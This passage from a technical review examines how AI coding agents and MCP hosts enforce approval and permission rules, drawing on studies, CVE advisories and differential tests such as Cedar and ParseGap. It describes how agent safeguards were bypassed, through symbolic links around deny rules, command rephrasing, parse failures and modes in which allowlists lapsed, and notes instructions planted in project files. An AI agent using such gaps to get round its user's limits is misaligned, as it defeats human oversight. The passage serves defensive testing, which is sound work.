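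The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools that their servers label as safe. This figure covers only the tools that the search program flagged. Including the tools it missed would raise the share across all 41 hosts to at least 10.6%. Hosts could reduce this share by skipping the question only for tools labelled read-only, but users would then get even more prompts.

This rule also adds unnecessary prompts. The last column, which covers tools that looked destructive from their names or descriptions but turned out not to be, rises from 32.5% to 82.6%. Many ordinary tools would also trigger prompts, since most of the tools in Afsar's random draw had no annotations. A user who approves dozens of harmless calls a day may stop reading the prompts, and the study measured only whether a host asks, so the practical benefit could be smaller than the drop to 5.4% suggests.

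If servers refused whenever they couldn't get an answer, no destructive tool would run without approval, but 71.0% of pairs would end in a refusal. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the user would approve a call in the host and then see the server reject it. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that a server would need to refuse only if no one had asked for it, though the server would still have to trust the host's declaration.

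### Do application developers add the missing step?

According to Yao and colleagues, SDKs and workflow platforms leave approval to application authors by design. This is defensible for an SDK, because its maintainers can't know whether it will be used in a chat window or in an unattended overnight job. It is harder to defend for a finished chat application, whose developers know that a user is present. Of the 16 SDKs, seven have a dedicated approval option that is off by default, and five others let a developer insert a check before each call. The remaining four offer neither, so a developer has to build the whole step.

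It also assumes that application developers will add the step, and most appear not to. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, July 2026) examined 1,723 open-source GitHub applications with at least ten stars and reported that 37.2% had a blocking approval step, which stops a tool from running until the user responds.

More of the applications (77.2%) let the user turn servers or tools on and off in advance. This can keep a dangerous tool away from the model, but an enabled tool runs without further confirmation. One application in five had neither control. Most of these kept a log, which can show the user what an agent deleted but can't prevent the deletion.

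Majeed and colleagues' 37.2% is close to the 32% (8 of 25) of Yao and colleagues' applications that ask the user under a fixed rule by default. But Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step anywhere in the code, including one that a user might have to turn on, which would make their figure higher than a count of defaults. For example, they describe the chat application 5ire as asking the user before each tool call, while Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. The prompt may be optional, or it may have changed between the versions the two teams read.

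Other features of the July study could make its figure too low. A language model classified each application from at most 20 selected files and the README, so it could have missed an approval step elsewhere in the code. Nearly a third of the applications were developer tools or infrastructure, where an approval prompt may make less sense than in an assistant. The study also covered far more small projects than Yao and colleagues did. Still, both studies found a lack of approval steps using different samples and methods, so an unusual choice of hosts is unlikely to explain it.

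### Permissive defaults and broken promises

A host that runs a deletion without asking has departed from a recommendation in the specification, but if its settings and documentation never said that it would ask, it has still enforced everything it declared. The same behaviour becomes a failure if someone has promised otherwise:

| What the user was told | What happens | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
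| Nothing about approval | The host runs a deletion without asking | Permissive default |
| The server skips confirmation if the host can't pass on the question | The server deletes without asking | Permissive default |
| The tool requires the user's approval | The tool runs without it | Broken promise |
| The tool makes no destructive changes | The tool deletes files | False label |
| The host will ask before every call | The host sends a call without asking | Broken rule |

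Nearly everything that Yao and colleagues measured on the host side belongs in the first row. The Kubernetes server they cite, which manages groups of computers, belongs in the second. According to its documentation, its confirmation rules let an action proceed by default if the host doesn't support elicitation, so an operator who reads it can choose a different setting.

Shi and colleagues found a trading tool that submitted orders without the approval its description promised, which is an example of a broken promise. The wrongly labelled tools in 5.4% of pairs are examples of false labels. The live runs produced no example of the last row, since both hosts that showed a dialog followed the user's answer, but two hosts are too few to show that such failures are rare.

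The 30 tools that go ahead when they can't ask are harder to classify, because the study doesn't name their servers or report what users are told about each tool. If a tool's description says only that it deletes a database, running without confirmation is a permissive default. The same code contradicts a description that says the user will have to confirm, and does so on every host that can't pass the question on to the user.

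If a tool does not behave as declared, its developer can fix the bug, but there may be no bug to report if the default is permissive. In that case, Yao and colleagues advise application developers to turn on the approval option themselves.

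## What do published vulnerabilities show about permission rules in coding agents?

Yao and colleagues' live runs produced no example of a host breaking its own rules, but vendors of coding agents have fixed many such failures. They report them in security advisories, which describe a flaw and the versions it affects, and in changelogs, which list the changes in each release.

### How coding agents order their rules

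Several rules can match the same action, so a tester has to know which one should take precedence before deciding that a host has broken a rule. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, across all settings files. If either the user's or the project's settings deny a tool, the other can't allow it. Neither can override rules an organisation sets centrally.

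An allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule, so a user who wants to permit only one of a program's commands has to allow that command and write no rule for the others. In Manual mode, Claude Code then asks before running most of those other commands.

Users can also install add-ons that affect whether a tool call runs. A hook is a command that runs before each tool call and can block or approve it, but its approval doesn't override a deny or ask rule. A mod, which is code that runs inside Claude Code, can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the computer has no centrally managed settings and no company login. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) therefore advises users to treat an installed mod as part of the permission system. If a call runs despite a deny rule, a tester should check for mods before reporting a failure.

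Other products use a different order. Docker's agent software checks deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules. If a user allows all of a program's commands but adds an ask rule for one of them, Claude Code will ask before running that command, while Docker's software will run it without asking. Both behaviors match the products' own documentation, so a tester can't copy the expected results from one product to another.

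According to OpenAI's *Rules*, each Codex rule gives the beginning of a command and one of three decisions: forbid it, prompt the user or allow it. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision rather than checking the rules in a fixed order. When a line joins several simple commands, Codex checks each one separately and applies the strictest result to the whole line. If the line uses features that make it hard to split reliably, Codex checks it as a single command.

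A Codex rule can also include examples of commands that it should and shouldn't match. Codex checks the examples when it loads the file. If one gives the wrong result, Codex reports an error at startup instead of loading the faulty rule (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Execution Policy Rules*). OpenAI also provides a command that shows which decision a rule file gives for a particular command. Both features help users find mistakes in their rules before an agent starts work.

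### Deny rules and symbolic links

A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that points to a file or folder elsewhere. Suppose the user from the earlier example denies access to a folder of letters, but the permitted minutes folder contains a link to one of the letters. Opening the link opens the letter, and a checker that compares only the requested path with the rules will permit it.

Before version 1.0.120, Claude Code could open a file the user had explicitly denied if it had access to a link pointing to that file, according to *CVE-2025-59829 Detail* (2025), an October 2025 entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

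Four months later, a second record described almost the same failure. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), Claude Code did not strictly enforce deny rules when it reached a file through a symbolic link, and version 2.1.7 fixed this. The record listed no known exploitation.

Neither record explains why the problem was present after the first fix. The fix may have been incomplete, or a later change may have undone it. GCVE's *GHSA-4Q92-RFM6-2CQX* (2026), a copy of the advisory for the second flaw, lists every version before 2.1.7 as affected, including those with the first fix. This suggests that the fix was incomplete, but whoever entered the range may not have tested the older versions.

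A developer who retests the originally reported case after every release will find out if a later change undoes the fix, but won't find related cases that the fix never covered. Finding those requires tests of the rule's whole purpose, which here is to keep the agent from reaching a file by any path.

Claude Code now compares its rules with both the requested path and the file it leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. In the example, Claude Code blocks the link to the letter because it fails the allow rule for the minutes and matches the deny rule for the letters.

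A gap still remained until version 2.1.268. A deny rule that named a folder through a link did not apply when the agent used the folder's real location. Anthropic documents this as a change in behaviour. The fix came after late August 2026, more than ten months after the first record, and was at least the third correction Anthropic made to how deny rules treat links.

### Rules that lapse in some modes

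Agents can run in several modes, and a permission rule that works in one may fail in another. Google disclosed two flaws of this kind in its coding agent, Gemini CLI, in one advisory in April 2026 (OSV, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, 2026).

Gemini CLI users could set an allowlist that limited the agent to a few harmless shell commands, but a flaw made the tool ignore the detailed restrictions in a mode that approves actions without asking. An agent allowed to run one command could then run any command. Google had recommended strict allowlists for automated jobs that read messages from strangers, where planted instructions are a particular risk and no one is watching the agent.

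The other flaw was that Gemini CLI automatically trusted a project's folder in headless mode, whereas in interactive use it loaded the project's configuration only after the user had marked the folder as trusted. An attacker could therefore submit a change containing a malicious configuration file and run code on the machine that reviewed the change.

Version 0.39.1 fixed both flaws. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-12537, appeared two months after the advisory and describes only the configuration file flaw. It links to the advisory, which also covers the allowlist failure. The record listed no known exploitation at that time.

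The fixes also disrupted some users' work. Google warned that automated jobs might stop loading their settings until someone marked the folder as trusted, and that some jobs that relied on commands outside their allowlists might fail without an error message. The allowlists had never permitted those commands, so the new refusals are not over-blocks. But a user whose job stops working may respond by making the allowlist much broader than necessary.

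Claude Code sessions that ended in plan mode could resume outside it. Plan mode lets the agent read files and propose a plan, but normally blocks edits to the project until the user approves the plan. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026), a summary of the changelog, lists a fix for this bug, which affected the VS Code extension and some headless runs when the user hadn't set a mode. A test within one session would have missed the bug, because plan mode worked until the session ended.

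A rule can also weaken when the checker can't parse a command. The release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90* list several fixes to permission checks for PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell. One fix addresses "deny-rule degradation" after a command failed to parse, which suggests that deny rules were not fully enforced in these cases. The entry gives no CVE identifier, severity rating or further explanation, so a reader can't tell which commands got through or how much damage they could have done. For Bash, another shell, Anthropic's documentation now states that Claude Code asks for approval if it can't fully parse a command.

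### Smaller fixes and the need to repeat tests

Changelogs contain many more fixes to permission rules, most of them described in a single line. Some of the Claude Code fixes from summer 2026 appear in Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) and in a July summary by Classmethod (2026):

| Declared limit | What Claude Code did | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for fetching web pages | Did not apply them to domains approved in advance | 2.1.162 (June) |
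| Deny rules for files in the user's home folder | Missed some ways of writing the path | 2.1.163 (June) |
| An organisation's central rules | Sometimes did not apply them | 2.1.163 (June) |
| An allow rule for edits in one folder | Also approved edits in folders with the same name elsewhere in the project | 2.1.214 (July) |

The last flaw shows why allow rules need testing too. A user who allowed edits in one folder had not agreed to edits in every folder with that name. Claude Code now applies such an allow rule only to the folder directly under the current one, but still applies a deny rule with the same pattern at any depth.

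According to an entry in Anthropic's changelog, a user's allow rules could also override ask rules in the organisation's central policy, which should have taken precedence. An administrator who tested only the central policy, on a computer without any user rules, would have seen every prompt appear as expected.

Anthropic was still changing the order of precedence for Claude Code's permission rules in November 2026. Until 6 November, Claude Code could prompt the user about a command covered by a deny rule if a narrower ask rule named that exact command. Anthropic's changelog shows that Claude Code now refuses such commands. The documented order already required this, so a tester who checked the software against it a month earlier could have found a failure that no longer exists.

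The documented policy also changes. On 9 November, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that tool calls made by a mod no longer trigger a prompt, even if the user has an ask rule for them. Deny rules still apply. Any earlier test that expected a prompt for these calls would be out of date.

Claude Code went from version 2.1.241 on 23 August to 2.1.322 on 12 November, an average of one version number a day. Over the same period, Soldani found that Anthropic added 41 pages to the documentation index and removed 29, leaving 203. A test result is therefore evidence about one version, judged against the documentation of that time. To find out whether a rule still holds after an update, someone has to rerun the test and check whether the expected result has changed.

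### Loading a rule and enforcing it

A coding agent can accept a permission rule without an error and still not enforce it. For example, Claude Code accepts a deny rule that names its search tool and a folder, but the rule doesn't stop the tool from searching that folder. The user has to write a rule against reading the folder instead. Anthropic documents this, but a user who hasn't read that part of the manual may assume the first rule works because it produced no error.

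Claude Code warns at startup if a deny or ask rule names a tool it doesn't recognise, which catches many spelling mistakes. But it skips this check for names that contain an underscore, including the names of all MCP tools. A user who misspells the name of an MCP tool that deletes files may therefore get no warning that the rule against it has no effect.

The examples in a Codex rule file provide a stronger check, but they only test whether a rule matches the text of a command. Codex doesn't run the command, so a passing example can't show what the command would do or whether the user understands the decision in the rule. An allowed command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. A user might add an allow rule just to avoid repeated prompts and thereby remove the operating system's limits on that command, and every example in the file would still pass. OpenAI documents this effect and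 labels the rules experimental.

Even a check made just before an action can be out of date by the time the action happens. After a program checks that a path leads to a permitted file, another program might replace that file with a link to a prohibited one. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.90 list a fix for such a flaw in the handling of compressed archives. When Claude Code's tools open an approved file, they now confirm that the path still leads to the location the checker approved.

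Checks at setup are still worthwhile because they are quick and can catch a mistake before it causes harm. But only an attempt to carry out the forbidden action shows whether the agent blocks it. Soldani's checklist for users includes this step, to confirm that their deny rules for sensitive files actually block access. SaltBench's developers ran the same kind of test with a planted marker file and found that their sandbox didn't cover the agent's own file-reading tool.

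### When is a gap a vulnerability?

Advisories cover findings that vendors accepted as vulnerabilities. They don't show how many reports vendors rejected, or why. The closest published explanation is in the vendors' documentation, which describes what their rules are not meant to do.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule about a shell command matches the text of the command as the model usually writes it. The same program can often be started in another way that the rule may not match, so Anthropic states that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". It recommends the sandbox to users who need a limit that doesn't depend on a command's wording.

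This is a reasonable position, since comparing text can't catch every way to start another program. A tester who bypasses a command rule by rephrasing the command may therefore have found only a documented limit, although users can't see that limit from the rule's short form.

Anthropic has also closed some gaps of this kind. In April 2026, its changelog listed a security fix that made deny rules match commands started through certain other programs. In November, Claude Code began applying the same file checks to copying and moving commands whether the model writes their short names or their full paths. A gap can therefore be a documented limit in one version and a bug in the next if the vendor decides to fix it. Testers can avoid much of the argument over whether a gap is a bug by recording both what the software did and how it was documented at the time.

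Some promises are too vague for a tester to prove that they were broken. Anthropic says it makes a "best-effort attempt" to apply read rules to all built-in tools that read files. If one of those tools read a denied file, a tester could show that the rule failed, but Anthropic could reply that it had never guaranteed complete coverage. Still, both symbolic link flaws received CVE identifiers, so this wording hasn't prevented Anthropic from treating such failures as vulnerabilities.

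Severity ratings don't settle how serious a broken rule is, either. They usually follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and has several versions in use. The same flaw can get very different scores, as records from Spain's national cybersecurity institute show in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026):

| Flaw | CVSS version 4 | CVSS version 3 |
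|---|---|---|
| Claude Code deny rules and symbolic links (CVE-2025-59829) | 2.3, low | 6.5, medium |
| Gemini CLI configuration file in headless mode (CVE-2026-12537) | 10.0, critical | 7.8, high |

The Gemini CLI flaw scores more than four times as high as the Claude Code flaw under CVSS version 4, but the two scores are close under version 3. OSV's copy of Google's advisory lists different scores, including 10.0 under version 3.1, although that advisory also covers the allowlist flaw.

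CVSS estimates how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much harm could follow. GitHub rated the Claude Code flaw low on the assumption that the attack needs particular conditions and some involvement from the user, and that its direct effects are limited. For the owner of a denied file, the deny rule still failed. A low score is a reason to fix other flaws first, but it doesn't mean that the rule mostly worked.

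### What 171 advisories measure

The largest published count of these flaws comes from Li, who collected public advisories from July 2025 to October 2026. The count was background to an experiment comparing agents' decisions with the effects of the commands they allow. After removing duplicate identifiers, Li counted 171 advisories about ways to bypass approval of shell commands, or more than ten a month. Of these, 58 concerned ten mainstream products, including Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, and the other 113 concerned OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

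OpenClaw accounts for two thirds of the advisories, almost twenty times the average for the other ten. Its controls may well be weaker, but the count alone doesn't show how much weaker, because the count also depends on how many people looked for flaws and how OpenClaw's developers reported them.

Researchers are more likely to find flaws in a product if many of them examine it, they can read its source code, or the vendor pays for reports. The two Gemini CLI flaws reached Google through its reward programme, and a researcher on HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, found the second symbolic link flaw in Claude Code. A vendor that encourages such reports may have more advisories than a competitor whose product has just as many flaws.

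Vendors also differ in what they publish. One may issue an advisory for every fix, while another mentions some only in a changelog, as Anthropic appears to have done with the deny-rule weakening in version 2.1.90. The number of advisories also depends on how a vendor groups its findings. Google described two separate flaws in one advisory, while Anthropic issued separate advisories for two nearly identical symbolic link flaws.

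The count also covers only the approval of shell commands, so it may not include failures in other permission rules, such as those for an agent's file tools.

An advisory count can't rank products by safety, because nobody knows how many attempts failed or how many hours researchers spent on each product. In Li's experiment, all eight agents permitted some actions that the test policy prohibited, including four agents that are not among the ten mainstream products in the count. The count can still show that flaws in shell approval are common enough to deserve regular testing, and the advisories give testers real cases to repeat.

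## How does a differential test compare what an agent permits with what then happens?

Differential testing looks for flaws systematically, whereas advisories record flaws that someone happened to find and a vendor chose to publish. A tester gives the same input to two systems, or compares a decision with what then happens, and investigates every disagreement.

### One input, two programs

The method is much older than AI agents. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes using it on compilers, which turn source code into something a computer can run. A generator wrote random C programs, several compilers processed each one, and the tester looked at any case where the results differed.

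Differential testing reduces the work of finding an oracle. Nobody can work out by hand what millions of random programs should print, but a computer can easily detect when two compilers give different answers, so the tester has to examine only the disagreements.

Two compilers can disagree without either being wrong, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. McKeeman therefore reran each disputed program with extra checks and discarded it if it broke the standard. Two compilers can also share a mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that they are correct.

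McKeeman also counted compiler settings as part of the input, and the first run with randomly chosen settings immediately exposed a bug. A permission test similarly needs both a proposed action and a policy, because a checker that handles an action correctly under one policy may fail under another.

### Cedar and its formal model

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has applied the method to access decisions. Its open-source language Cedar lets developers write policies that permit or forbid an action. For the club's minutes, one policy might permit members to read the files and another might forbid suspended members from doing so. If P is the set of permit policies that match a request and F is the set of forbid policies that match it, then:

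Decision = allow ⇔ P ≠ ∅ and F = ∅

At least one policy has to permit the request and none may forbid it. In every other case, Cedar denies the request.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the software that makes these decisions. The production version is written in Rust, a language suited to fast programs. The other is a much shorter model written in Lean, a language that lets developers prove statements about their code and have a computer check the proofs. The team proved, for example, that a request is always denied if a forbid policy matches it.

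A proof about the model applies to the production code only if the two behave alike. To check this, the team generates millions of policies and requests, runs them through both versions and compares the outputs. Each test runs for six hours a day. For parts without a model, such as the code that reads policy files, the team tests general properties. For example, writing out a policy and reading it back should give the same policy.

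| Method | Part of Cedar | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the model | Validator, which checks policies for errors before use | 4 |
| Differential testing | Authorizer, which makes the decision | 6 |
| Differential testing | Validator | 4 |
| Property testing | Parser and formatter, which read and lay out policies | 8 |
| Property testing | Validator | 3 |

A differential test shows that two versions disagree, but a person still has to decide which is right. Not all six bugs in the second row are cases in which Cedar let in the wrong person. In one, the error was in the model, which rejected a valid internet address. In another, the two versions measured the length of a piece of text differently, and the team dropped the feature because it would confuse users.

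Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their random tests missed. Three involved malformed input that the generators didn't produce, and three were in functions that the tests didn't call. The tests never generated an input that triggered the other three. One of these was an error in the operation that determines whether a user or file belongs to a group. Many access rules depend on that operation, so even millions of tests can miss a serious bug.

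### Why random requests test so little

Most random requests are poor tests of an access system. If a generator creates a policy and a request separately, the two will rarely involve the same user or file. When they don't, both versions will deny the request because no policy matches it, so comparing them reveals almost nothing.

*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues replaced the engine that controls access to AWS's own services and makes more than a billion decisions a second. They wrote generators that produced matching policies and requests, so that many requests got past the first checks. They then compared the old engine with an early specification of the new one and found 13 differences.

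They later ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests, starting with 0.1% of the samples they collected and eventually comparing all of them. This exposed seven more mismatches, all due to errors or omissions in the specification. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 samples, and AWS put it into service in 2024.

This test used the old engine as the oracle, so the result is strong evidence that customers' existing policies would keep working as before, but not that every old decision was right. This suited Chakarov and colleagues, who aimed to preserve existing behaviour.

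Cedar now also controls some agents' tool calls. AWS offers a gateway between agents and their tools, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that customers could attach Cedar policies to the gateway. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a gateway that enforces these policies blocks every call that no policy permits and hides tools that the policies would always deny.

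The Cedar tests provide good evidence that the engine will apply these policies correctly to the calls it receives. But the engine receives only a description of each call, including the caller, the tool's name and its arguments. If a tool labelled as a search also deletes files, the production engine and the model will both allow the call, so comparing their decisions won't reveal the problem. To detect the deletion, a test must compare the decision with what the tool actually did.

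### How ParseGap compares a verdict with an effect

ParseGap, which Li published in November 2026, makes this comparison for shell commands in eight coding agents. In these agents, a checker reads the text of a command and decides whether it may run. If the command is allowed, the agent passes the same text to a shell, which interprets it again. The checker's decision is sound only if its interpretation covers everything the command will do.

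Each test has four steps:

1. **Verdict.** ParseGap gives the command to the vendor's own checker, without modifying it, and records whether the verdict is allow, ask or deny. Li did not rewrite any vendor's logic, since a copy could add or remove mistakes.
2. **Execution.** ParseGap runs the same command separately in a container, an isolated environment with no network connection. It resets the workspace before every run, so that one command can't affect the next.
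3. **Observation.** Monitors record which programs start, which files change in the workspace and what changes in selected places outside it.
4. **Comparison.** ParseGap compares these effects with a reference policy and then with the checker's verdict.

The command runs in the container whether the agent allows or refuses it, so the tester can see what a refused command would have done as well as what an allowed command did.

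Li's definition of a violation can be written in symbols. Let s be the command and σ the state of the machine before the run, including its files and settings. Eff(s, σ) is the set of effects that the monitors record, Proh(Π) is the set of effects that the policy Π prohibits, and δ(s) is the checker's verdict. Then:

s is active ⇔ Eff(s, σ) ∩ Proh(Π) ≠ ∅

s is a violation ⇔ s is active and δ(s) = allow

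A violation therefore requires both a prohibited effect and permission from the checker. If A is the set of active inputs in a test, the over-allow rate is:

|{s ∈ A : δ(s) = allow}| / |A|

Under this definition, a verdict of "ask" is never a violation, even if the user would approve the command without reading it.

The oracle has to be independent of the decision it judges. In *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, Jing (2026) reports testing a command checker with a rule meant to compare each command with what the user had declared. For one round of tests, Jing derived the declarations from the commands themselves, so the two always matched and the rule could never apply. The results looked normal, although that part of the test had measured nothing. ParseGap avoids this problem because its evidence about effects comes from running the command, not from the checker's interpretation.

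### Inputs that do nothing

Many methods of generating attacks also produce some harmless failures, such as a command that contains a syntax error or refers to a file that doesn't exist. Running such a command does no damage, so allowing it shouldn't count as an over-allow, and refusing it shouldn't count as a success for the checker.

| What happens when the command runs | Checker allows it | Checker asks or denies |
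|---|---|---|
| It has a prohibited effect | Over-allow | Correct |
| It does useful work within the policy | Correct | Over-block |
| It fails without doing anything | Not counted | Not counted |

Li's six sets of attacks contained 4,546 candidates. When run, 372 of them had no prohibited effect, which left 4,174 active cases. Although the inactive candidates were only 8% of the total, including them could have changed the results noticeably without reflecting any difference in security. Suppose a checker allows 1,000 of the active cases, an acceptance rate of 24%. Adding the inactive ones would lower that rate to 22% if the checker refused them all, or raise it to 30% if it allowed them all.

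Jing took similar care with 313 cases from an earlier Windows study. Only those that could be expressed on Linux were usable, and a different verdict on the new system wasn't automatically an error. A rate calculated over all 313 would have mixed real failures with cases that no longer applied.

Li's sets range from replays of published advisories to automatically generated variants. Many cases exploit the same weakness, and some may appear in more than one set, so the number of active cases is not the number of flaws. One set of generated variants supplies 64% of the total, so an average over all 4,174 cases would mostly describe that set. The same checker allowed about 2% of the cases in one set and 71% in another, so Li is right to report the sets separately.

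Which cases count as active also depends on the policy. Li selected the active cases under a read-only policy, then reused them to test two other policies. The rates for those two policies measure how often a checker allows an effect that the read-only policy prohibits. The policy being tested may not prohibit that effect, so allowing it doesn't always break a rule.

### Checking that the restriction was on

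If an agent deletes a protected file during a test, its permission rules may have failed, or the tester may have misspelled a setting so that the rules never loaded. A control helps distinguish the two. The tester keeps the same settings and tries an ordinary action that the rules should clearly block. If the agent blocks it, the rules are active, and the deletion is much stronger evidence of a gap in enforcement.

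Controls should also include actions that are supposed to succeed. Without them, an agent that crashed or refused everything would appear perfectly secure. For this reason, Jing paired each set of deliberately bad inputs with a valid one, as Huang and colleagues did in their test of file access.

Li included 28 controls in the live trials, in which a language model operated the complete, unmodified product. Ten were harmless actions that should go through, and 18 were actions that the agent's rules or sandbox should block. Li ran each control with two models, and all 56 runs gave the expected result.

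A blocking control passed only if the product itself recorded a refusal, because when nothing happened, the model might simply not have attempted the action. The controls show that each product's restrictions worked in at least these simple cases, but they can't rule out a mistake that affects only the more complicated commands.

### What ParseGap found

Li traced the violations to 17 causes, after merging variants that exploited the same faulty decision. Fifteen are enforcement defects, and the other two are permissive defaults in headless mode. All eight checkers allowed some active cases.

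A command's effects can differ from what the checker allowed because the checker and the shell parse the command differently, because a permitted program has effects that the checker doesn't account for, or because the command runs under weaker confinement than the user configured.

A sandbox or another safeguard may still contain a command that the checker wrongly allows. The live trials tested this with 33 cases under configured rules for each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash:

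| Outcome under configured rules | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited effect | 32 | 24 |
| Product blocked the tested command | 1 | 1 |
| Model altered the command, and the product asked for approval | 0 | 2 |
| Model issued no command | 0 | 6 |
| **Total** | **33** | **33** |

With the DeepSeek model, prohibited effects occurred in 73% of trials instead of 97%, but most of the difference comes from six trials in which the model didn't try the command, so the product's rules had nothing to block. Of the 27 trials in which the model did issue a command, 24 (89%) ended in a prohibited effect. A tester who looked only at the final outcome would have counted the six trials without a command as successes for the permission rules.

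That caution may not last, because a user can switch models and the same model may respond differently to another request. In a smaller test on two of the products, Li placed the instructions in a project file instead of giving them to the model directly. They had the intended effect in all nine trials with the OpenAI model and in three of nine with the DeepSeek model.

Li chose commands that were likely to expose a failure, and the main trials told the model directly to run them. The trials show that such failures can occur in complete products despite active restrictions, but the 97% and 73% don't measure how often an ordinary task or a real attacker would trigger one.

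Li also ran 13 trials per model in permissive modes. Prohibited effects occurred in all 13 trials for one model and 10 for the other. Li excluded these trials from the main result because the products' defaults allowed the actions.

### The trade-off between over-allow and over-block

A checker could pass all 4,174 attack cases by refusing every command, so Li also tested each checker on ordinary commands under the read-only policy. Of these commands, 161 only read information and should have run without a prompt, while 316 did something else and should have been stopped.

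| Checkers | Read-only commands stopped | Other commands allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One that Li couldn't give a matching policy | 0% | 69% |
| Four that rarely stopped read-only commands | 2–4% | 4–17% |
| One in between | 11% | 6% |
| The two strictest | 17–23% | 0.6% |
| ShellPlan, Li's proposed replacement | 7% | 0% |

The vendors' checkers mostly follow the expected pattern. The two strictest allowed only two of the 316 commands they should have stopped, but also interrupted about a fifth of the legitimate ones.

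Strictness doesn't guarantee better security. The checker in the middle of the table stopped more legitimate commands than any of the four above it, but it also allowed more prohibited commands than the best of those four.

ShellPlan did better than the two strictest checkers on both measures. It doesn't pass approved text to a shell. Instead, it turns a limited range of commands into a plan, checks the plan and carries it out directly, which removes the second interpretation. Its cost depends heavily on which commands an agent uses:

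| Read-only commands | Stopped by ShellPlan |
|---|---|
| A set of 160 standard development commands | 0% |
| The larger set of 161 commands | 7% |
| 456 steps from agents' recorded work on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems | 25% |
| 108 steps recorded from OpenHands, another coding agent | 100% |

ShellPlan stopped every OpenHands step because that agent begins each command by changing folders, a common pattern that ShellPlan doesn't support. Tests on the first two sets of commands didn't reveal this problem. An over-block rate is of little use for predicting how a tool will work with a particular agent unless the test commands resemble the ones that agent writes.

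ShellPlan's effect on task completion also depends on the model. On harmless tasks, six leading models completed 56 of 60 with ShellPlan and all 60 without a checker. Four smaller models completed 18 of 40 with ShellPlan and 33 without a checker. After a refusal, the stronger models could usually find a permitted way to do the same work. Two fifths of the tasks deliberately specified syntax that ShellPlan doesn't support, so the test was harder than ordinary use in this respect.

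Li designed both the test and the replacement, and repeatedly revised ShellPlan after finding faults in it, so the perfect score on attacks is weaker evidence than the same score from an outside team. To reduce this problem, Li set the rules for the tests on recorded work before running them. In the SWE-bench test, ShellPlan allowed 348 commands, five of which changed a bookkeeping file used by version-control software. The read-only policy prohibits changing any file, but Li had listed this one as an acceptable exception in advance. The over-allow rate is 5/348 (1.4%) under the literal policy and 0/348 with the exception. Which figure is more useful depends on whether the user cares about that file.

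Jing also measured both kinds of error. Without Jing's checker, 25 of 65 test commands had side effects that the policy prohibited. With the checker, none did, and it blocked no harmless command. Jing counted these cases by inspecting the files rather than relying on the verdicts. The test was much smaller than ParseGap, and again the checker's developer ran it.

### What the method can miss

ParseGap detects only the effects that its monitors record, which are started programs and lasting changes to files, but not the disclosure of information. If an agent with access to the minutes folder read a private letter in another folder, ParseGap would not count a violation, because Li excluded such reads from the study. The over-allow rate therefore does not measure whether a checker prevents disclosure, even when the rate is low.

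Even file changes can be hard to record. Jing compared the files before and after each run, but in 3 of 117 runs the comparison couldn't fully account for what had happened. If a command creates an object while running, the earlier record doesn't include it, so a change made through that object may be hard to trace.

A vendor could also dispute the choice of policy, because Li's reference policy describes effects, while many products' rules name commands. If a user allows a program by name and the program then changes a file, the vendor could argue that its checker applied the translated rule correctly and that the rule is at fault. Anthropic takes a similar position when it documents that a command rule isn't a security boundary around a program.

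This objection has some merit where the problem is a program's own behaviour, but it doesn't justify a checker parsing a command incorrectly. It also doesn't help a user who chose a list of apparently harmless programs in order to keep an agent read-only. The objection does mean that some of the 15 defects may lead to a debate about what the product was supposed to guarantee, as well as to a fix.

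The results also apply to a narrow range of software. Li ran the commands only in Bash 5.2 on Linux. Other shells can interpret the same text differently, so the results may not hold for PowerShell on Windows. The study covers product versions from November 2026 and excludes closed products whose terms prohibit automated testing. For three products, Li took the isolated checker from development code but used a released version for the live trials. Yao and colleagues' live run of opencode showed that such differences can matter.

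Nobody outside the affected projects can yet repeat the full study, because the preprint leaves out the details an attacker would need to reproduce the unpatched defects. Li reported the defects privately to the active vendors and maintainers on November 22, 2026, starting a 90-day disclosure window that ends on February 20, 2027. Li plans to publish the missing details once fixes are available. Two of the eight projects had already stopped accepting changes, so their users may never receive a fix.

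## What other ways of testing enforcement have been published?

ParseGap compares a checker's verdict on a command with what the command does. Four other published designs address different questions: whether a sandbox was working before an agent used it, which of a system's checks stop a violation, where in the system to enforce a rule, and whether an agent needed a permission at all.

### Testing the sandbox before the agent starts

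Li's trials of ParseGap included controls to confirm that each product's restrictions were on. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) present Boundary-Bench, which makes a similar check in every sandbox before the agent starts, using three kinds of probe:

| Probe | What it attempts | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | An operation that the policy forbids | Failure |
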